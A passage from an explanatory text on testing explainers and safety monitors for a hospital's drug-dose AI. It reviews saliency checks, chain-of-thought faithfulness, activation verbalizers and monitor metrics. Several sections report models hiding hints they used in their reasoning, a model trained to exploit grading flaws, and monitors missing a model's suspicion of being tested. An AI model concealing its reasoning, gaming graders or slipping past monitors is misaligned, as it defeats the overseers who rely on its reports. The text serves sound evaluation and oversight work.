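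For images, these methods produce a saliency map that highlights the pixels with high scores, and developers used to judge the maps largely by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed why that is unsafe. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the new maps with the originals. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that explains the network should change a great deal. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed this test. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network the team randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised many layers, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals.

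In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained the network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorized the labels. It could then only guess on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten zero. The team found that such maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. People found the maps convincing because an object's outline seems like a sensible thing for a network to use.

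Failing the randomized-weights test disqualifies an explainer for any task that depends on what the system learned, but passing it doesn't show that the explanations are correct, because an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong each time. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the methods passed fully and that, for some of the others, the numerical measures disagreed with visual inspection. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) reports a later finding by Yona and Greenfeld that the outcome also depends on the data. The test therefore cannot be the only basis for choosing between methods.

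*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that popular attribution methods often disagree about which inputs matter most, in what order and in which direction, and that practitioners choose between them by rules of thumb. In the insulin study, for example, SHAP's scores showed no significant link between a patient's age and the insulin dose, while integrated gradients showed none for kidney function. He and colleagues count both results against the methods, because age and kidney function matter medically. But the results could also mean that the network made little use of one of these inputs, and the comparison cannot show whether the network or the method is responsible.

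*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, some attribution methods can be no better than random guessing at answering basic questions about how the output responds to a changed input. The result covers methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline input, and whose scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each.

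Suppose, for example, that a model sets a dose from kidney function alone, and a patient gets 10 mg more than the baseline patient. The score for kidney function must then be 10, because the scores have to add up to the difference. But one such model might raise the dose if this patient's kidney function were slightly better, while another might lower it. The score is 10 in both cases, so a doctor can't use it to tell how the dose would change if the kidney test was slightly off.

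Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. Newer tests of explainers largely do this, but attributions are still used. For example, the insulin system went live at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai in December 2022, and doctors there can open a list of the ten most important items behind each dose.

### A model's own written reasoning

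Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The hospital could show doctors the assistant's chain of thought instead of using a separate explainer. This text is fluent and often sensible, but the model may have reached its answer in another way.

In the usual test, the tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint at one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor favors B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, so the tester checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. If hints change 100 answers and the reasoning mentions the hint in 30 of those cases, the model scores 30%.

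Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran this test with six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, the reader sees what looks like an ordinary argument for the hinted answer, with no sign that anything was left out. The tester knows about the omission only because the model gave a different answer to the same question without the hint.

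These models are old now, and the rates vary a lot with the model and the test. In an experiment described in *Lie to Me* (2026), three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the experiment used only one kind of hint, a user's stated opinion. The paper also describes a different test, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes into it or paraphrase it. If removing half of the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, that half probably did not produce the answer.

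*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on standard questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically opposite questions and justifies it differently each time. Models trained to reason were more faithful, but not entirely. These models produce two texts, the thinking and the final answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how far the two diverge. If the doctor sees only a short reason in the final answer, the tester has to score that reason, even when the hidden thinking discloses more.

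In 2025, the evaluator METR responded that the hint experiments mostly use easy hints. A model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out, so it doesn't have to write about the hint. When a hint is hard enough that the model must reason through it in writing, the text usually shows that reasoning. This is reassuring for someone monitoring a model for elaborate misbehavior. It helps the hospital less, because a wrong dose can have a simple cause, such as an old prescription that the assistant copied from the patient's record.

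Good results on hints may also fail to carry over to other questions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) discusses a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points in the hint setting but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions. The team also trained models to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change their own behavior. After training, the models did about as well as a stronger outside model that had read the same conversation. But a different model trained on the same data predicted their behavior just as well. In this experiment, at least, a model had no special insight into its own behavior, so the hospital has no reason to assume that the assistant explains its doses better than an outsider would.

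Training the models to write open-ended explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak models predict the trained model's behavior, but they misled strong models with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A certifier who tested the explanations only on weak models would have approved them.

### Models that describe another model's activations

Some newer explainers translate the overseen model's activations into words. In principle, they could reveal a cause of the model's behavior that its output never mentions.

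*Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models trained to answer questions about activations. The developers usually take a copy of the model being overseen, fine-tune it lightly, and insert the activations into its prompt where words would normally go. An engineer could then ask, for example, whether the assistant took the patient to be a child.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains a model's activations without being asked questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the overseen model together, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer turns one activation into a short text, and the reconstructor receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the verbalizer's reward. They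 measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their NLAs for Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8.

#### Where the description comes from

A description from either kind of explainer may reflect the overseen model's processing, input text that the explainer recovered from the activations and summarized, or knowledge from the explainer's own training. If the hospital's explainer decodes "kidney disease" from the activations and adds "so the assistant lowered the dose", the second half could come from medical knowledge it learned in training.

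Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, designed experiments to separate these sources. They tested two earlier methods of the same type, one that fine-tunes the explainer and one that does not, on questions such as which currency a country uses. As a control, they gave the same model the original text and no activations. With Llama 3, the fine-tuned explainer and the text-only control both averaged 64%, and the other method averaged 38%. With Ministral, the text-only control averaged 68%, the fine-tuned explainer 61% and the other method 27%. The benchmark could not show that an explainer had read anything about the overseen model, because the text was enough to answer the questions.

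The team then made up people with invented home countries, foods and sports, and taught these facts only to the overseen model, so any correct answer from an explainer had to come from that model's activations. Both explainers scored zero on every attribute, even though the overseen model had learned the facts. In another version, the team used realistic facts but shuffled them, so that a person's name no longer suggested the right country. The explainer's answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones the overseen model had learned.

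In the most telling control, Li and colleagues reversed the roles and taught invented facts to the explainer but not to the overseen model. A faithful explainer should have scored zero, because the overseen model didn't contain those facts. The two methods scored between 12% and 50%, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses account for some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but even those guesses used values that the overseen model had never learned.

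These explainers are small and older than the current ones. Activation oracles have passed a harder test, in which they extract a secret word from a model that hints at the word but never states it, so they cannot copy it from the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) nevertheless lists hallucination, vagueness and the recovery of input text among current oracles' problems. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies blind spots, where an oracle can fail to report particular concepts even when they are present in the activations. The assistant may therefore have taken a patient's allergy into account even if the oracle does not mention it.

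#### What a good reconstruction shows

An NLA has a built-in test, which is whether its reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that passing this test shows only that the description carries enough information to recreate the activation, and leaves open whether it describes what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that training compares each rebuilt activation with a single target, so a description never has to rule out a rival account. For example, "The patient has kidney disease" and "the assistant is lowering the dose because of kidney disease" might lead to nearly the same rebuilt activation, although only the second is an explanation.

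Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not reward faithfulness, and they report that NLAs make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate. For example, one NLA described a passage on Korean historical records and named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighboring words were more reliable. The reconstructor offers a weak check on single claims. Deleting a true claim from the description usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to determine whether a particular claim is true. These results all concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it, and there is no comparable reference for checking claims about what the model was thinking.

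More training does not reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the descriptions became more informative. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that under the standard training recipe, descriptions became more useful for predicting behavior but also gained more unsupported details. The paper proposes a different training signal that keeps the usefulness and limits the growth in invented detail. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training phase that rewards true claims and penalizes false ones. Accuracy rose, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. Applying the reward throughout training made the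 descriptions vague.

A certifier should ask for the accuracy of an explainer's individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges whether each of 1,517 claims from a released NLA is true of the activation and grounded in it.

#### Whether the description predicts behavior

Karvonen and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether such explainers reveal causes. They collected surprising behaviors of language models in ordinary conversations and looked for the cause of each by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma was describing code that contained a function named randomNum, with parameters named max and min. Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers' agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error occurred in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused it.

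The researchers made a quiz from thousands of such experiments. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong language model, read the conversation and a proposed edit and estimated whether the edit would change the behavior substantially. The right answer was yes if the edit shifted the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points and no if the shift was at most 15. Opus took the quiz with the conversation alone, and again with access to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (an older tool that breaks activations down into labelled features).

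None of the tools helped. With Gemma as the overseen model, scores changed by −0.012 to +0.004 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and every confidence interval included zero. Different predictor models and more calls to the tools gave the same result. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior. But when the edit did change the behavior, the NLA's output described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the claims.

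Bazzani and Mossing obtained a better result with a different question and a weaker reader. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, tasks such as guessing the native language of an essay's writer. It was more accurate with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the essay, so the descriptions revealed information that the model could not report. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essay, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either text. A supplier can make almost any explainer look useful by comparing it with a poor reader of the raw text, so the certifier should insist on a comparison with the best available reader.

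The quiz is also limited to behaviors with a clean cause that an edit can expose, while these explainers matter most where no such edit exists, such as when a model detects signs that it is being tested. An edit can expose most causes of drug doses. For example, the assessor can change a patient's stated kidney function and run the assistant again.

### Doctors, explanations and wrong answers

The tests described so far are calculations that need no doctors. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* distinguishes such tests from simplified experiments with laypeople and from evaluations in which experts perform real tasks. The hospital needs the last kind to determine whether the explainer makes the unit safer, because the explainer can affect safety only through what the doctor does.

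*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They judged two patients without AI and six with it. The researchers used a standard AI model for three of those six and a deliberately biased one for the other three, for instance one that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

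| Condition | Change in diagnostic accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard AI, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Standard AI, with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased AI, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased AI, with explanation | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heat maps may have helped or done slight harm. Clinicians who saw them with the biased model were still 4.9 to 13.2 points less accurate than at baseline. A trial that used only the standard model would have shown clinicians doing slightly better with explanations, but not that explanations failed to fully offset the effect of a biased model.

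The heat maps in this trial openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to Malcom and Smith's University of Michigan article on the study, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The heat maps weren't misleading, but most clinicians evidently didn't use the clue they gave. A faithful explanation helps only if the reader can tell that the reason it gives is bad.

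Newer trials differ in their average results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and saliency maps. The gain from adding saliency maps was not statistically significant.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, either without AI or with help from GPT-4 in different formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis. Part of the gain may come from the advice itself, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and in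 75% when it did not. The advantage remained when the team adjusted for this difference, but disappeared when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, although this removed many informative cases.

Spitzer and colleagues' results on wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that step-by-step reasons help physicians spot the model's errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% when they saw the diagnosis alone. With a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, the rate was 63% to 80%. These percentages are rough because few cases had wrong advice, but they are the ones that matter for a safety claim.

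*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* supports the same conclusion. Physicians diagnosed cases on their own, then with a language model's output, then with its reasoning as well. Biased outputs limited their performance, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect, though the estimates are very imprecise.

The insulin study comes closest to the hospital's case. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the suggested dose, then with explanations too. Their average error fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10. All the clinicians went through the three conditions in the same order with the same patients, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

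He and colleagues then added a control that other trials should copy. For ten cases, without telling the clinicians, they replaced the real explanations with shuffled ones that matched inputs to the wrong effects. The benefit shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for junior doctors, who had gained the most from the real explanations. This reassuringly suggests that the doctors were reading the explanations and not just trusting the system because it had some, but it also means that bad explanations can do damage.

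### Using an unreliable explainer to find faults

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use an NLA's descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then test by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the response. These examples were evidence of faulty data whether or not the NLA's descriptions were faithful.

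An explainer used like this can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. If one lead in ten is right and each takes an hour to check, finding a real fault takes about ten hours of checking instead of a month. It also doesn't matter whether the lead came from the overseen model's activations or from the explainer's own knowledge.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the leads are worth much. They took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested a cause, including the Russian replies, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. In at least 60% of attempts for each case, the correct cause was among the model's first three guesses, so an engineer could have got the same lead by asking a chatbot. The comparison may be a little unfair, because whoever wrote the descriptions already knew the answers and could have unintentionally included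 revealing details. Still, a developer who wants credit for an explainer's leads should show that they are better than guesses made from the behavior alone.

The case for explainers is stronger when nobody knows there is a behavior to explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in its grading. Automated investigators using an NLA found the underlying cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably done. Karvonen and colleagues caution that behaviors implanted by such narrow training stand out in the activations as foreign to the conversation, while natural faults usually don't.

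The defence therefore applies to developers looking for bugs, auditors deciding where to test next, and investigators reconstructing an incident. They have time to check a lead, and a false one only creates some extra work. The defence does not apply to a doctor at the bedside, who has a minute to decide and cannot rerun the assistant with different kidney data, or to a safety case that cites the explanation itself as evidence.

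Engineers can check what an explainer reports, but when it finds nothing, they have no lead to check. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but an explainer called the NLA detected this suspicion less often than simply reading the text did. Even the NLA's descriptions of words right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Developers who cancel tests because an explainer found no fault are relying on it not to miss any, which is why aviation's rules for tool qualification are stricter in that case.

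### A test protocol for the drug-dose explainer

The hospital's assessor can combine these methods into five steps. The numbers are illustrative, and the assessor should set the pass marks before seeing any results.

1. Turn each reason into a prediction. "Slow kidneys lowered the dose" means that the dose would be higher if the patient's kidneys were healthy and everything else stayed the same. If most reasons are too vague for this, the explainer fails here.

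2. Edit the record and rerun the assistant. Take 200 of the assistant's unsafe doses and 200 safe ones. For each, change the input that the explainer named, and separately one that it did not name but a doctor might suspect. Kidney function appears in lab results and in free-text notes, so the edit has to change both. Run each version 30 times, and count a reason as confirmed if the edit shifts the share of runs that give the original dose by at least 50 percentage points and as refuted if it shifts it by at most 15. Report the unsafe doses separately. Then have a strong language model guess the reasons from the record and the dose alone. If it does as well as the explainer, the explainer adds nothing to what a good reader could work out.

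3. Plant a bad cause. Add a note to the record that a colleague usually gives 40 mg. Among the cases in which the note changes the dose, count how often the explainer mentions it.

4. Change what the explainer reads. If it uses activations, give it those of another patient, or of a copy of the assistant with randomized weights, and check that its reasons change. Next, teach a test copy of the assistant an invented rule about an invented drug, such as halving the dose for left-handed patients, and see whether the explainer finds it. Finally, teach the rule to a copy of the explainer and use an assistant that has never seen it. An explainer that still cites left-handedness is making up reasons from its own knowledge.

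5. Run a randomized trial with doctors of the kind who will use the system, including junior ones. One group sees the dose alone, a second sees the dose with the real reason, and a third sees it with a reason shuffled from another case. The main results are the share of wrong doses that doctors accept and the share of right doses that they reject. Average accuracy is a poor substitute, because with unsafe doses on only 1% of queries it would hardly register them.

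The assistant has to answer about 20,000 queries to produce 200 unsafe doses, which pharmacists then have to find. The trial also needs about 385 independent judgments of wrong doses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong doses accepted, at the usual 5% significance level. In practice it needs more, because each doctor makes several judgments and these tend to resemble each other.

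The explainer might fail steps 2 to 4 and still reduce the number of wrong doses that doctors accept. If shuffled reasons work just as well in the third group, the benefit probably comes from making doctors pause, and a plain reminder to check the dose would do the same without giving them false information. If doctors accept more wrong doses with the real reasons than with none, the hospital should remove the explainer from doctors' screens, even if its reasons passed every other test. Its developers can still use it in the laboratory to look for faults.

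## Testing a monitor on its own

A monitor is easier to test than an explainer, because its output for each dose is either right or wrong. Pharmacists mark the unsafe doses in a set, and the tester checks whether the monitor flags the same ones. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the doses, because a monitor can do very well on one set and miss nearly every unsafe dose in another.

### What monitors read

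The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* sorts monitors mainly by whether they read the inputs, internal activations or outputs of the system they monitor.

An input monitor can raise an alarm before the system answers. The simplest ones compare basic statistics of a camera image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. They detect a faulty sensor or bad weather but miss a new kind of object in a clear picture. Others use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error triggers an alarm. In the hospital, an input monitor might flag a newborn's record if the assistant had been trained only on adults' records. Its developers would need no access to the assistant, but because the monitor would examine only the input, it could not identify which ordinary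 patients the assistant gets wrong.

Activation monitors are more closely tied to the system's own weaknesses. Besides probes, they include monitors that record the range of each activation over the training examples and raise an alarm when a new input produces an activation outside that range. The survey found no settled rules for choosing which layer to read, and the best choice varies by dataset.

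The simplest output monitor uses the system's own confidence, which is risky because neural networks can assign high confidence to wrong answers. Some output monitors check for contradictions, such as an object that flickers in and out of successive video frames. Others compare the answers of several models, or change the input slightly and check that the answer stays the same, but both methods need several runs for every input. The hospital's monitor reads the patient's details together with the suggested dose, so it is both an input monitor and an output monitor.

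### How developers build a learned monitor

*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* describes a seven-step process for building a monitor when nobody can check the system's answers during use. Its example is a network that reads speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy on clear images.

First, the developers list conditions that could cause errors, in this case haze and blur, and write formulas that add them to an image. For haze, each pixel x becomes (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour of the fog and ε runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (only fog). Second, they apply every combination of five haze levels and five blur levels to 4,110 images, producing 25 versions of the dataset. Third, they measure the sign reader's accuracy on each version. Fourth, they label each version with what the car could safely do at that accuracy: drive normally at 70% or more (15 versions), drive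 slowly between 40% and 70% (seven versions), or stop below 40% (three versions). Finally, they divide the images into training and test sets, train a second network, the monitor, to predict the label from an image, and test it. The monitor chose the right label 92% of the time.

The 92% doesn't measure coverage, because each label describes a whole set of images. The monitor learns to recognize conditions in which the sign reader often fails, not the particular signs it misreads. In a set labelled for normal driving, the sign reader may get up to 30% of the signs wrong, and a monitor that chooses the correct label lets all those errors through. The test was probably also too easy, because the developers shuffled the images before dividing them into training and test sets. The monitor could have trained on a photograph with a little haze and then been tested on the same photograph with a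 little more.

The developers plan to try the process on patient data, where they expect the first step to be the hardest. Missing laboratory results or a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms might be the hospital's equivalents of haze and blur. More recent work focuses more on how a monitor affects the system. For example, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores a learned monitor for a car's perception by how much safety it adds and how often it intervenes unnecessarily.

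### Coverage, false alarms, precision and delay

Suppose the hospital's assistant answers 100,000 queries and gives an unsafe dose on 1,000 of them. The monitor catches 95% of the unsafe doses and wrongly blocks 2% of the safe ones.

| | Monitor blocks the dose | Monitor lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe dose | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Safe dose | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are real. Here it is 950 out of 2,930, or about a third, so a pharmacist who reviews the blocked doses will find nothing wrong with about two out of three. Safe doses outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. The rate would have to fall below 1% for half of the alarms to be real, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be real.

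A monitor's precision on a test collection is a poor guide to its precision in use unless unsafe cases are equally common in both. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a precision of 99.03% for a *guard model*, a language model trained to classify prompts or answers as harmful. The model caught 96.7% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.05% of the harmless ones. Together, these figures imply that about 90% of the test prompts were harmful. If only 1% had been harmful and the model had caught and wrongly flagged prompts at the same rates, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would have been correct.

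A monitor's false alarm rate matters as well as the share of harmful queries it catches. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), two guard models, Llama-Guard and ShieldGemma, each blocked more than 98% of the harmful medical queries. Llama-Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical queries, while ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. If one query in a hundred were harmful, about 13% of Llama-Guard's alarms would be real, compared with about 43% of ShieldGemma's.

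*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that include the monitor's effect on the rest of the system. In the simplest version, each is a share of all inputs. Safety gain is the share on which the monitor stops an error (0.95% in the hospital's case), residual hazard is the share on which an error gets through (0.05%), and availability cost is the share on which the monitor rejects a good output (1.98%). The first two add up to the assistant's failure rate of 1%, and safety gain divided by that rate is coverage.

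The general version measures harm instead of counting errors. If a system produces 95 slight overdoses and five fatal ones, a monitor that misses only the five fatal ones has the same coverage as one that misses only five slight ones, but it leaves a much larger residual hazard. A false alarm can also do harm, for instance by delaying an urgent antibiotic.

*Delay* is the time from the first sign of a failure to the protective action. An alarm that comes too late to avert the failure counts as a miss. A car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres in half a second. The hospital can usually wait a few seconds, unless the assistant shows its answer word by word and the doctor reads the dose before the monitor has checked it. Allowing more delay can also reduce false alarms. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* suggests that a monitor could wait for several high-risk inputs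 in a row before it warns.

All these figures depend on the threshold, which the supplier may have chosen for customers with other priorities. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the formula Google's developers used to set theirs, which gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. That makes sense for a service in which attacks are very rare, but a hospital would probably give more weight to missed attacks, and if it lowered the threshold, it would need a new set of figures.

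The number of unsafe cases in the test also matters. If a monitor catches 190 of 200 unsafe doses, its true detection rate for doses of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%. The safety case depends on the share it misses, which could then be anywhere from 3% to 9%.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Researchers often test monitors on a different skill: noticing *out-of-distribution* inputs, which are unlike the training data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and articles, explains that developers watch for changes in the data as a stand-in for errors because the right answers are often unavailable while a system is running. But in a certification test, the assessor can find out the right answers and doesn't need a stand-in.

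An input's unfamiliarity is also a poor guide to whether the assistant will make a mistake. The assistant may get the dose right for a patient with a very rare disease, even though the case is unfamiliar, and get it wrong for a 60-year-old with pneumonia who looks like thousands of patients in its training data.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured the difference on image classifiers. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained objects the classifier had no category for, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images altered on purpose to cause errors. Testing each pairing on two network designs gave 54 scenarios. The team then simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar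 one, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch.

The perfect detector did best on new kinds of object, where the classifier is always wrong. Even there, it missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of the experiments, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more on the other two types. It also rejected many correct answers, because a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image. One classifier was still right on 80% of moderately brightened images, compared with 94% of the originals. It is also unclear exactly how bright an image must be to count as unfamiliar.

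The 7% is probably optimistic for real use, because it depends on the share of unfamiliar images in the test. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on every image of a new object. In a test with 100 images of each type, a perfect detector of new objects catches 100 of the 106 errors. If there is only one image of a new object for every 100 familiar images, it catches one error out of seven.

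Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on the test. Outside-the-Box was clearly the most cautious when the team scored the monitors on detecting the model's errors, but not when it scored them on detecting unfamiliar images. A certifier who chooses a monitor by how well it detects unfamiliar data could therefore pick the wrong one.

Detectors of unfamiliar data may still be useful alongside other monitors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the approach the network was built for. The second compares four properties of the image, such as brightness, with the training images. The third compares the network's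 activations with those recorded for its correct detections. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images. Together, the monitors caught 48% of these errors but also rejected 39% of the images the network got right.

A monitor that rejected a fifth of the images at random would catch about a fifth of the errors. The position monitor rejected 20.5% of the images and caught 23% of the errors, and the image monitor rejected 19% and caught 20%, so neither did much better than chance. The activation monitor also caught 20% of the errors but rejected only 11% of the images. The comparison is a little unfair to the position monitor, because its job is to keep the network within its approved conditions, even if the network would work correctly outside them.

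When the team added heavy noise to the images, the network failed on 82% of them, and the activation monitor caught only 6% of those failures, presumably because the noise disturbed the activations it relied on. The image monitor caught all the failures, but only because it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out unfamiliar images first, then looking for errors among the rest. They also concede that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in a safety-critical system.

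### When the data differ from the training data

Like the system it monitors, a monitor can fail on inputs unlike its training data. Google's developers trained their probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, some short and some embedded in up to about a million tokens of code.

| How the probe combines its scores for single tokens | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
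|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window (the design they selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Sum of the highest single-token scores from 20 scorers | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |

The four designs perform similarly on short prompts. On long ones, the plain average misses almost every attack, because a request of 50 tokens hardly changes an average over 900,000. Taking the highest score fixes this but can cause false alarms, because each additional token is another chance for a harmless passage to score high. The last design flags most ordinary long prompts. The selected design avoids both failures, but the results on short prompts could not have shown this. The hospital should ask whether the supplier's unsafe doses came with short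 summaries or full records, since some of its patients have twenty years of notes.

False alarm rates also vary with the data. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, such as how a famous past attack worked. The hospital's equivalent is an unusual but correct dose, such as a large dose of morphine for a patient who has taken it for months. If the supplier tested the monitor only on routine prescriptions, the 2% false alarm rate will underestimate the rate in a cancer ward.

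Guard models can also lose accuracy on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares the accuracy of ten guard models on public benchmarks and on prompts written for the study. One model scored 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts, possibly because it had seen the benchmarks in training. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B had the smallest drops, 6.5 and 9.9 points, although their overall accuracy was lower. A buyer who relied on the published scores might have rejected both.

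Suppliers can look for this problem by leaving whole sources out of the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this for classifiers of malicious prompts, with 105,000 samples from 18 datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so if the tester splits the samples at random, a classifier can score well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. That doesn't work on a dataset left out of training. The hospital's supplier could likewise leave out all the cases from one hospital, or all those involving one class of drugs, and test the monitor on them.

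Results for probes that detect deception are mixed. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions did poorly across varied tests of deception, partly because they had learned accidental features of their training data. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), larger probes with more training data did much better. They were trained on a collection of false statements but also detected sabotage by AI agents in quite different settings. They beat every text monitor that read only the agents' actions, at a fraction of the cost, although false alarms may still be a problem in practice. Probes can therefore perform well on new kinds of data, but a certifier would need to test whether a particular monitor does.

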